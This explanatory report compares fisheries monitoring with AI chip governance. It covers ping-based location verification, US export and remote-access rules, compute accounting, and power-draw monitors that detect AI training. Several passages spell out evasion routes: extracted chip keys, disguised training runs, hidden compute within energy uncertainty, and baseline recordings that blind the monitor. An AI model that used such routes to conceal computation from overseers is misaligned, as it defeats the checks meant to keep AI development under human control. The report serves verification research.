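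The EU's fisheries control regulation, revised in 2023, will make cameras compulsory from January 2028 on vessels of 18 metres or more that pose a high risk of breaking the landing duty. England plans to require cameras on large trawlers that catch shoaling fish such as mackerel and herring from November 2028, if Parliament's timetable allows, according to Defra's *New cameras and sensors to help protect fish stocks & marine life* (2026).

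That decision followed a trial on one volunteer vessel, the 118-metre freezer trawler *Frank Bonefaas*, which collected data for nearly 18 months. Reviewers used the footage to check catch documents, see whether the crew kept everything it caught, and estimate unwanted catch. Defra, the UK environment department, calls the trial successful, but its announcement includes no error rates. The managing director of the company that runs the ship said that "fitting cameras is the easy bit" and that the work now lay in analysing the data (News Anyway, *Defra to require large pelagic trawlers in English waters to carry cameras*, 2026).

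### How much footage someone must watch

Reviewing all the footage would take a large staff. James and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes about 20 minutes to assess five cod-like species in one ordinary trawl haul. Even at that speed, reviewing the 37,000 events that New Zealand's cameras recorded between July 2024 and June 2025 would take more than 12,000 hours. Officials there reviewed about 27% of them, according to Seafood New Zealand, down from about 30% in early 2024. By late 2025 the share was 22%.

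A sample can be enough to catch a skipper who makes many false entries. If reviewers choose sets at random and always recognise a false entry when they see the footage, the calculation is:

chance of reviewing at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − share reviewed)^(number of false entries)

If reviewers check 10% of sets, they have a 90% chance of missing any given false entry. If there are ten false entries, they have a 35% chance (0.9^10) of missing them all, which leaves a 65% chance of finding at least one. With 22 false entries, the chance of finding at least one is 90%.

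| Share of sets reviewed | Chance of finding a single false entry | Chance of finding at least one of ten | False entries needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 45 |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 22 |
| 22% | 22% | 92% | 10 |
| 40% | 40% | 99% | 5 |

The size of the fleet doesn't affect the chance of detecting false entries. A skipper who falsifies one entry a year will usually escape, but one who does it on every trip will almost certainly be caught. Missing footage lowers the chance of detection. In the 2014 snapper trial, reviewers had usable images for only 70% of the tows they had selected. At that rate, a 10% review covers only 7% of tows, and the chance of finding at least one of ten false entries drops from 65% to 52%.

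The skipper must also be unable to predict which sets the reviewers will choose. New Zealand selects footage at random, but reviews a higher share in fisheries that put protected species at greater risk. A vessel in a low-risk fishery is therefore reviewed at less than the average rate of 22%, and the table overstates its chance of being caught.

Finding a false entry is much easier than measuring total discards. Suppose a vessel makes 200 sets in a year, dumps 2 tonnes of fish on each of five of them, and dumps none on the rest. The true total is 10 tonnes. Reviewers who watch 20 random sets have a 59% chance of seeing none of the five, and would then estimate zero. If they see one, they will multiply its 2 tonnes by ten and estimate 20. James and colleagues report that reviewing 5–10% of hauls was enough to audit skippers' own figures, but that a study of a Scottish fishery with many species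 found that accurate estimates from footage alone required about 40%.

Most programmes keep the logbook as the main record of discards and use cameras to check some of its entries. If those entries are accurate, officials can rely on the rest too, because the skipper did not know which ones they would check.

### What a camera cannot see

Quotas are measured in weight, which has to be estimated from camera footage. In the New Zealand trial, crews put undersized snapper into bins, and reviewers estimated the weight from how full each bin looked. Skippers' figures correlated closely with those estimates (0.78 to 0.96 on the five vessels) but were consistently lower. Nobody weighed the fish, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from errors in the reviewers' estimates. The reviewers also assumed, without measuring, that all the snapper in the bins was undersized.

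The method worked only if crews handled the fish as agreed, in separate bins and at one or two places in front of a camera. On one vessel, the crew sometimes emptied the net straight into the hold and sorted the catch below deck, out of view. That vessel's skipper recorded 70% less discarded snapper than the reviewers estimated. Pria and colleagues warn that mixing snapper with other species or discarding elsewhere on the vessel would also bias the camera estimate.

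Large mixed catches are the hardest to review. Fish pass on a conveyor belt in several layers, and the reviewer has to tell similar species apart from above. James and colleagues suggest changing the belts so that fewer fish appear in each frame. Longliners bring fish aboard one at a time, which makes counting much easier, but the Australian reviewers still had trouble identifying the discarded fish.

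A camera also has to be on, and sensors on the New Zealand trial vessels missed 10% of reported tows, partly because skippers forgot to switch the system on. Crews know where the cameras point, so a few could learn to discard fish out of view.

Crews behave differently when they are monitored, and cameras affect them differently from observers. A skipper who takes an observer on one trip in ten knows which trip it is. In the North Pacific, where managers projected observed bycatch onto the whole fleet's quota, crews avoided areas with many unwanted fish while an observer was aboard. A camera films every trip, and reviewers choose what to watch afterwards, so a skipper cannot save illegal discards for unmonitored trips. But this leaves no unmonitored trips for comparison, so scientists can't use footage from 2025 to work out how much the same crews discarded in 2015, when nobody was filming.

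### Letting crews discard on camera

Under New Zealand rules in force since 18 December 2025, crews must keep their cameras recording while fishing, doing related work such as sorting the catch, and travelling to and from the grounds. They may switch the cameras off at other times, such as when at anchor or drifting, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries. If a vessel has no footage for a period, its position reports can show that it was moving slowly, but not whether the crew was asleep or sorting fish.

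In June 2026 the Ministry for Primary Industries also proposed new logbook codes for fish returned to the sea. Its *Proposed amendments to certain commercial fishing disposal reporting codes* (2026) describes one code for fish that crews must put back because of a catch restriction, and another for damaged fish that they may put back but must still count against their annual entitlement. Separate codes help a reviewer see which rule the crew thought it was following.

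A more ambitious plan would have let crews throw back quota fish when a camera or observer was monitoring them, as long as they counted the fish against their entitlement. A 2025 impact statement from the Ministry for Regulation explains that vessels without monitoring would still have to land the fish. Crews would save the cost of storing and landing unwanted fish, while paying for the quota it used. But nobody would weigh the discarded fish, so the recorded weight would depend on the skipper's estimate and what reviewers could judge from the footage.

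The government put the plan in its Fisheries Amendment Bill, which would also have restricted access to the footage. In June 2026 the minister, Shane Jones, told a committee that the bill would not go ahead in that parliamentary term (Pearse, *Controversial fisheries reforms abandoned, minister cites 'disharmony' in Parliament*, 2026). By mid-2025 the ministry had not released any footage to outsiders, so the public had to rely on its officials' account of how well the logbooks matched it.

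## What locating AI chips proves

New Zealand put cameras on vessels that it was already tracking, but governments do not yet track AI chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and several other countries through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A researcher quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says BIS has no reliable way to know where a chip goes after its first export.

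In the Transformer article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes a common smuggling route. A company in Malaysia or another third country imports chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. A shipment may hold anywhere from a handful of chips to 10,000. Location verification, which checks that a chip is in the country or at the site where it is supposed to be, is meant to expose such transfers.

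### How a ping limits the distance

The leading method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a trusted server. The verifier sets up these servers, called landmarks, in known places. In each exchange, called a ping, a landmark sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns the result. The landmark records how long the reply took, and the signature shows that the reply came from that chip and not from another machine closer to the landmark.

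Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go out and back:

greatest distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the round trip takes 20 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 4,000 kilometres through fibre, so the chip is within about 2,000 kilometres of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and equipment along the way adds delay. A very cautious verifier would allow for a radio link, which carries signals about 50% faster than fibre, and set the limit at 3,000 kilometres.

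Suppose the server is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip there could not reply over fibre in under 26 milliseconds, and a 20-millisecond reply rules out Shenzhen. But the Chinese island of Hainan is only about 2,000 kilometres away, which is too close to the limit to exclude. A 10-millisecond reply excludes both, but it does not show that the chip is in Singapore, because Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta are also within 1,000 kilometres.

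An operator can delay a chip's reply to a ping but cannot make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel, so a smuggler can make a chip look farther away but not closer. Hoefer (2025), a government relations strategist, objects in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that a smuggler could route pings through other computers. That would defeat a check based on internet addresses but not a timed ping, because a computer in Singapore that forwards the ping to Shenzhen still has to wait for the answer to come back. Hoefer also points out that operators could disable the pings, which is harder to counter.

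IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) compares timed pings with more familiar ways of locating a device. GPS can be accurate to a few metres, but someone with about $200 of equipment can fake the signal, and satellite signals may not reach chips inside a data centre. Using nearby mobile masts or wifi routers is accurate to between 50 and 500 metres in good conditions, but it relies on insecure systems and usually needs an extra antenna. Timed pings are accurate to between 10 and 1,000 kilometres. IAPS therefore distinguishes finding a chip anywhere in the world, which still has unsolved problems, from showing that it is not in a banned country, which is much easier.

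The second task is still difficult near a border. If a permitted site is 100 kilometres from a banned country, the reply has to arrive within a millisecond, so the verifier needs a server nearby. IAPS also warns about "dark fibre", private cable that carries messages faster than the congested public internet. This can mislead a verifier who estimates distance from typical internet delays, though no message can travel faster than light.

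### What CSET recommends

In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The report judges each tracking method on its accuracy, its resistance to cheating, how easily it can be repeated and whether a verifier can confirm the result. Besides pings, the methods include other forms of geolocation, inventory software, and inspections by mail, by video and in person. CSET found pings and physical inspections the most feasible.

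It recommends using the two together. Pings cost less than visits and scale better as companies deploy more chips, so they would produce leads for inspectors to follow up in person. Fisheries authorities similarly use vessel positions to decide where to send patrols.

CSET would first let each company choose its own method. After a trial period, BIS could require whichever worked best. A single body would keep track of where each chip should be, even after several resales. CSET also wants an independent organisation certified by BIS to run the servers, because a company that checked its own customers would have a conflict of interest.

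On cost, CSET says only that a system would be feasible but "non-trivial". IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The cost may be lower if verifiers can rent existing servers, as a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips did. Inspections would cost extra.

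CSET expects the system to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it concludes that the system has significant shortcomings, which limit its net value and have received too little attention.

Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its secret key. A smuggler could then use a small computer in Singapore to sign replies for a chip in Shenzhen, much as a skipper might clone a tracking unit. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead, and their method recognised up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests.

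Missing replies are also hard to interpret. A chip may not reply because someone has smuggled it out and disconnected it, or because it is broken, switched off or still in its box. If 2% of a site's 10,000 chips are offline on an ordinary day, 200 stolen chips would only double the number that don't reply. IAPS treats a missing reply as a reason to investigate, and an inspector would then have to visit the site.

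### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own tool

Congress is close to requiring some form of chip monitoring. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the act was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill by 11 November 2026.

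On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed agreed to include it in the final text of the defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The act would have the Commerce Department require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Either would satisfy the requirement, but inventory software, which reports which chips an owner has, does not necessarily time a signal, and CSET rates it less robust than pings. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. According to *The Chip Security Act* by CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, the act does not require kill switches or geofences, which could disable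 a chip outside a permitted area.

The chip industry opposed the plan. In July 2025 two trade groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, wrote to the House committee that the tracking requirements were "burdensome" and might cost too much without achieving their aim. They asked for a full technical review before any legislation. Eastland reports that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

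The demonstration on H100 chips showed that the basic exchange works, which answers part of this objection. It did not show that the system would work against determined smugglers or across the many data centres that hold such chips. The industry also feared losing foreign customers who distrust monitored chips, and a technical review would not resolve that concern.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, introduced in 2025, to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where the chips are. The rule applies to neoclouds, which specialise in renting out computing power for AI. Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

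Fleet Intelligence runs as a program on the customer's servers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the program reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia operates. On Nvidia's two newest chip generations, which do not include the H100, it can also check cryptographically that the hardware is genuine.

Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That figure shows how widely customers have installed it, but not how well it detects smuggling. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or how auditors will confirm a chip's location. It has also not disclosed any penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia runs the service itself, whereas CSET recommends an independent operator.

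### Renting a chip in another country

Even perfect location data would not reveal a common way around the export controls. A company in Shanghai can open an account with a data centre in Malaysia, send its data and code over the internet, and train a model on chips that never leave Malaysia. A ping measures the distance between the chip and the landmark server, so the reply takes the same time wherever the customer is.

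Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but for several years they appeared to be free to rent them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to China. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

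BIS changed its policy with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how fast a set of chips can compute. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. If each chip sustained one petaFLOP per second, 750 chips would take just over four years to do 10^26 operations, roughly the scale of the largest training runs.

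The limit applies to one data centre, or to several that share computing resources or workloads. A customer who rented 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators would apparently stay below the limit at every site, although BIS can also require a licence by notifying a company directly.

The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs permission if it later starts providing the restricted access. A lawful chip can therefore become unlawful when its operator signs a new customer, even though the chip stays in the same rack and its ping replies don't change.

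Evidence of such a violation has to come from customer records. BIS expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns those customers. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping. A customer could still hide behind a front company, as smugglers do. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. To check whether that exemption applies, officials would need to know what the chips were doing as well as who rented them.

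It is unclear whether BIS had the authority to make the rule. Export law covers goods, software and technology sent abroad, while renting out computing power is a service. BIS had supported a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The bill would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over such rentals, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, and Nvidia has said it supports such legislation. The AI Overwatch Act, which lawmakers have agreed to attach to the same defence bill, also contains provisions against remote access. BIS maintains that its existing ban had covered these rentals since 2023.

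### Rules that location can verify

The table applies this to several kinds of rule. It assumes that the pings work and that nobody has extracted a key.

| Rule | What location checks can show | What else a verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| No chips in a banned country | That chips which reply are outside it | An explanation for chips that do not reply |
| Chips must stay at a declared site | That they are in the right area | An inspection of the building |
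| No chips for companies with a Chinese parent | Where the chips are | Ownership records |
| Limited remote access for such companies | Where the chips are | Customer records, and sometimes records of use |
| A cap on the chips a party owns | Where the known chips are | Evidence that none are hidden |
| A limit on the size of a training run | Where it could have taken place | Records of what the chips computed |

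The first rule is the best suited to pings, but it becomes harder to check once some chips may lawfully enter the banned country. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, opened the way for some sales of H200-class chips to China. Finding an H200 in Shanghai therefore doesn't prove smuggling, and an official would have to match that chip to a licence. The January rule also limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States, and checking that limit requires sales records.

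Precise location matters for rules about clusters, such as the model treaty's threshold of 16 H100s. Two chips that both reply from within 50 kilometres of a server may be in the same rack or in different towns. An inspector at the site can check whether they are wired together, which pings cannot show.

A cap on ownership might seem ideal for location checks, because it concerns only hardware. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks:

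- confirming that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed
- confirming that they have the required properties
- accounting for all use of known data centres
- confirming that nobody has hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips

An ownership cap requires the last of these, plus a count of the known chips. What the chips computed is irrelevant to it.

Suppose the cap is 100,000 chips and a party declares 90,000, all of which reply from their declared locations. If the party has another 20,000 in an unlisted building, it is 10,000 over the cap, but the replies from the declared chips are the same whether or not those extra chips exist.

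A verifier could look for the missing chips with a mass balance like the one for southern bluefin tuna. A handful of companies design and make advanced AI chips, so the verifier could start with the number made and subtract those sold to others or scrapped. IAPS suggests a central registry that records each chip's identity, buyer and location. But if the world has made 1 million such chips and the count is uncertain by 3%, the margin of error is 30,000, more than the 20,000 in the hidden building. The method is even weaker for a state that makes its own chips, as China increasingly does, because the state controls the production records.

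For hidden sites, Baker and colleagues also suggest whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, with satellite images as a supplement. Some of these need little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work. The success of a whistleblower programme, for example, depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are.

A party can also stay within an ownership cap and, by renting chips, use far more computing power than the cap would let it own. If it owns 90,000 chips and rents another 50,000 abroad, its declaration of ownership is correct and complete without the rented chips. An agreement meant to limit computing power would have to count rented chips, which would require customer records.

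Verifying a limit on training requires still more information. IAPS suggests that locating a large cluster could give a rough idea of the size of the model being trained there. It mentions a US executive order of October 2023 that required reports on clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed for 30 days would perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations. That is only an upper limit, and the cluster could do far less training with its chips in the same place.

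## Counting the computation done on known chips

A verifier who knows how many chips a site has, how fast they run and how long they were on can work out the most computation the site could have done. A limit on training applies to the part that went into one model. Compute accounting tries to find that part by subtraction. Baker and colleagues describe it as comparing the sources of computation with its uses, to check that the declared uses explain everything. It is a mass balance like the one for southern bluefin tuna, with operations instead of tonnes:

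unexplained operations = operations the chips performed − operations in declared work that the verifier has checked

Checking the declared work, for instance by running part of it again, is a separate task. Subtracting the declared work from the total also requires a figure for how much computation the chips performed, and computation can't be weighed the way a landed catch can.

### From chips to operations

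The simplest estimate multiplies four numbers:

operations = chips × peak speed × time × share of peak achieved

Ten thousand chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second could do at most 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. In practice they do less, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Baker and colleagues say that training runs commonly achieve around 50% of peak. At 30% to 50% of peak, the 10,000 chips would do 2.3 to 3.9 × 10^25 operations.

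Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that, under the European Union's AI Act, developers of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations must assess and reduce its risks and report serious incidents. If all the work in the example went into one model, that model passed the threshold at either share of peak. But the threshold applies to each model separately. If the same total were split equally among four models, each would have used less than 10^25, even at 50%. At 50%, the operator could also have used that total to train one model past the threshold in the first 24 days and answer users' questions for the other 66.

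For now, regulators rely on developers to report how the total was divided. Ansari reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that all three relied on self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

A higher limit can be much easier to verify. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26. The 10,000 chips could not reach that in 90 days even at full speed, so a verifier who had counted them would not need to know what they computed.

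A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, meaning how many binary digits the chip uses for each value. Shorter formats are less precise but faster. Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, has a peak of 19.5 trillion operations a second with ordinary 32-bit numbers, 312 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. A verifier who assumes 16-bit work will set the ceiling at half of what the chip could do in 8-bit. A rule therefore has to define which operations it counts. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

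### Matching declared work to chip time

Chip-hours are easier to count than operations, and cloud companies already bill by them. Baker and colleagues suggest that electricity meters on each server's power supply units could record chip-hours, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to protect the meters. The verifier can then ask how many chip-hours the declared work needed.

In the example, 10,000 chips over 90 days provide 21.6 million chip-hours. Suppose the operator declares a permitted training run of 2 × 10^25 operations, and the verifier confirms that it took place. The run needed 11.1 million chip-hours if the chips ran at 50% of peak, or 18.5 million if they ran at 30%. The difference of 7.4 million chip-hours is enough to train a second model above the EU threshold, using 1.3 × 10^25 operations at 50% of peak.

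If the verifier assumes 50% and an honest operator managed only 30%, those 7.4 million hours look like a hidden run. If the verifier assumes 30% and the operator achieved 50%, the operator could use the same hours for a real hidden run, and the verifier would attribute them to the declared one. Fisheries officials face the same choice when they use an assumed catch per day to convert days at sea into tonnes.

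Baker and colleagues would assume high efficiency, which makes it harder to hide work but causes more false alarms. To reduce the false alarms, they suggest using the best efficiency that operators achieve in practice and helping less efficient operators reach it. Between rival states, that help would transfer technology from one to the other.

The declared and performed totals can also differ when both are accurate. During training, a chip may repeat a calculation because storing the first result would take too much memory. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of an operator who declares a run of 10^25 operations when the chips did 1.5 × 10^25. The declared figure counts the operations the training required, without the repeats.

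A verifier who measures what the chips performed has to decide how much repeated computation to accept. If the verifier allows 50% extra, an operator who repeats nothing could declare a run of 10^25 operations and hide another 5 × 10^24. With no allowance, honest operators would have to train without repeating anything, which Baker and colleagues say would make training substantially less efficient. This problem mainly affects training, since inference doesn't normally involve such repeats.

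### Estimating operations from electricity

AI chips can count some of their own operations. Nvidia's H100 has counters for this, but Ansari considers them weak evidence if the operator is dishonest, because software can access them and the designers meant them for debugging. He cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

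The verifier can own an electricity meter and install it outside the chips. Every operation uses some energy, so the total energy depends on the number of operations:

energy = energy per operation × operations + overhead

Overhead is the electricity that doesn't go into calculations, such as what a chip draws while idle and what the cooling system uses. The meter measures only total electricity use. To work out the number of operations, the verifier also needs to know the overhead and the energy used per operation, and both depend on what the operator does with the chips.

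In the invented example below, a meter shows that one chip used 30 megajoules in a day, an average of about 350 watts. Energy per operation is in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The last column assumes the same reading for all 10,000 chips every day for 90 days.

| Energy per operation | Overhead | Operations by one chip in a day | Operations by the site in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 picojoules | 10 megajoules | 1 × 10^19 | 0.9 × 10^25 |
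| 2 picojoules | 5 megajoules | 1.25 × 10^19 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 0.5 picojoules | 10 megajoules | 4 × 10^19 | 3.6 × 10^25 |

The site used 7.5 gigawatt-hours of electricity in every row. It did too little computation in the first row to train one model past the EU threshold, but enough in the last row to train three. Lower overhead alone is enough to move the site across the threshold.

A fourfold difference in energy per operation is modest. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules per operation on an A100, a range of about 25 to 1. The number format had by far the largest effect, changing the energy by a factor of 13.5, while the values being multiplied changed it by a factor of nearly two. The chip's voltage, which rises and falls with its clock speed, probably adds a factor of about 1.5, but they could not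 control the clock, so they calculated that figure from physics.

The range narrows if the verifier knows what kind of work the chip was doing. Baker and colleagues suggest that a power reading might give several possible operation counts, such as one for training in a certain way and another for running inference. The operator would then have to produce the results of one of those workloads.

A few standard meters can measure a whole data centre's electricity use, but the verifier must then subtract the share used by cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment, and each subtraction adds error. Measuring the chips alone avoids those subtractions, but precise readings may require changes to the servers and thousands of separate sensors.

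### How much hidden work a meter could miss

Kimpson and colleagues also calculated how much undeclared computation a power reading could fail to rule out. They express it as a share of the chip's capacity, which is the number of operations the chip could have done in the same period at peak speed in the declared number format. A result of 0.1 means that undeclared work equal to a tenth of this capacity could go undetected, and a result of 1 means that work equal to all of it could.

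The calculation starts from the readings that the verifier has to accept as honest. Declared work can cost more or less energy, so the verifier cannot object to any reading up to the highest honest cost. If the work actually cost less, the difference could have powered something else:

hidden operations ≤ [(highest − lowest energy per declared operation) × declared operations + uncertainty in overhead] ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

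Suppose the operator of an A100 declares 16-bit work that takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, or 131 trillion operations a second. In the experiments, such work used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, so the declared work alone could draw anywhere from 144 to 287 watts. That leaves 143 watts in doubt, and the uncertain overhead adds another 41. The lowest energy measured for any operation was 0.51 picojoules, so 184 watts could power 361 trillion hidden operations a second, or 1.16 times the chip's peak of 312 trillion.

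The result can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use 8-bit numbers, which the A100 handles twice as fast. Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, and at 42% it only just fits. More declared work would leave the chip less spare time, and less declared work would provide less uncertain energy to draw on, so 1.16 is the worst case.

The 1.16 figure depends on several assumptions, some of which favour the verifier. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the meter is perfectly accurate and nobody has tampered with it, that the declared work really ran, and that the verifier has confirmed the work's number format by other means. A meter alone would therefore not quite achieve 1.16, and without the format check the uncertainty would be larger.

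The calculation also favours the cheat by assuming that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use the least possible energy at the same time, which real hardware may not allow. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also ran pairs of workloads on a second A100, matched so that an honest workload and one containing hidden work used the same energy. The most they hid in this way was 0.41 of the chip's capacity. For a verifier with a meter and a format check, the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

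### What further checks would add

The uncertainty falls as the verifier learns more. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last column applies the same share to the 10,000 chips over 90 days. This is only an illustration, because the measurements come from single chips of a different type.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work not ruled out, as a share of capacity | The same share at the example site (operations) |
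|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in the declared number format | 1.16 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| Its energy cost, from re-running it on the verifier's own chips | 0.34 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two AI workloads they measured | 0.071 | 0.55 × 10^25 |
| The chip was busy throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold chip | 0.059 | 0.46 × 10^25 |

Re-running the work greatly reduces the uncertainty only if the verifier also knows the clock speed at which the operator ran it; otherwise the uncertainty stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues say no method of establishing the clock speed can be deployed yet, so the last three rows describe what a verifier might achieve in future. An antenna beside the rack might one day reveal the speed by picking up the clock's signal.

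The 0.34 figure also assumes that the verifier's and operator's chips differ by no more than about 0.05 picojoules in the energy they use per operation. Chips of the same model differed by no more than 2–3%. If the two sides used chips from different makers and the gap were 0.2 picojoules, the figure would rise to about 0.54.

The next drop, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that the cheater does useful work. The least demanding operations in the experiments multiplied zeros, which accomplishes nothing, so Kimpson and colleagues instead used the figures for two realistic pieces of a language model. They present this as a case study and do not claim that all useful work is as demanding. A milder assumption is that a cheater training a powerful model would use 16-bit numbers, because training one with 8-bit numbers isn't practical. With only the format check in place, that assumption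 lowers the 1.16 to 0.66.

Even the lowest figure, 0.059, is a share of capacity, while a training limit is a fixed number of operations. For the 10,000 chips, that share leaves room for less than half the EU threshold over 90 days but nearly twice the threshold over a full year. At a site with 100,000 chips, it would leave room for nearly twice the threshold in less than six weeks. Larger sites therefore need more precise accounting.

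These results come from one type of chip, with energy readings from the chip's own counter. An external meter would also register losses in the power supply and cooling, which would widen the uncertainty. Kimpson and colleagues have not extended the calculation to a whole data centre, where the operator can choose how to spread the declared work across thousands of chips.

### Detecting that training is happening

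Many proposals for power monitoring aim to identify what kind of work chips are doing, not how much. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raised false alarms. Researchers have since published several experiments.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models in training and inference and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their software first classified the chip's work as AI or non-AI, then classified the AI work as training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on models that were new to it.

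Training is recognisable because it has phases that inference lacks. After the model processes some data, the chip works out how to adjust the model's internal numbers and then updates them. Memory speed probably limits the update, so the chip draws less power during this step. This brief dip in power is the clearest sign of training.

Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded four kinds of disguised training and tested the software on each kind after giving it examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of each of three kinds, and 48–88% of the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looks for the power dip raised the fourth figure to at least 98%. They set the rule so that it did not misclassify any of their genuine inference or non-AI recordings. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%. They ran these tests on a single chip, so the results may not carry over to other hardware.

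Accuracy on short recordings can mislead, because a day contains 17,280 periods of five seconds. If the software wrongly reported training in 1% of them, a chip doing no training would set off about 173 false alarms a day. A practical monitor needs a rule for combining recordings.

### Monitoring a site over hours and days

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested such a rule on 23.4 hours of recordings from an H200. The software learned only from the operator's declared work (reading users' prompts, generating text and sitting idle). It flagged any five-second period that looked different and raised an alarm when it had flagged three of five consecutive periods. It flagged at least 99.9% of the periods that contained forbidden training. On a test day, it caught all 188 usable episodes of training hidden within inference, some only five seconds long,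 typically within about three seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time, so the result is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform in a busy data centre. It raised no alarms during the active half-hour, but that is statistically compatible with up to six false alarms an hour during inference.

The method also depends on good recordings of the declared work. When one kind of declared work was missing from the recordings the monitor learned from, but present in those used to set its alarm level, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. The verifier would have seen the same result if there had been nothing to detect. Training during the baseline recordings can cause the same failure. Kimpson recommends witnessing the recordings and regularly testing the monitor with known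 training that closely resembles the declared work. Estimates of fish catches have a similar weakness when they rely on catch rates from false logbooks.

An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did undeclared work. The alarm went off just as readily when that work had nothing to do with AI, and when it was a training run that discarded every update and so produced no improved model.

A probe on every chip may not be practical. Kimpson, Baker and Graham, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), examined what a single meter for a whole site could detect. When thousands of chips train one model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the site's power draw rises and falls with this cycle. The cycle's pace drifts as hardware slows down or warms up, so the researchers adapted a method from sonar that follows a signal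 as its frequency changes.

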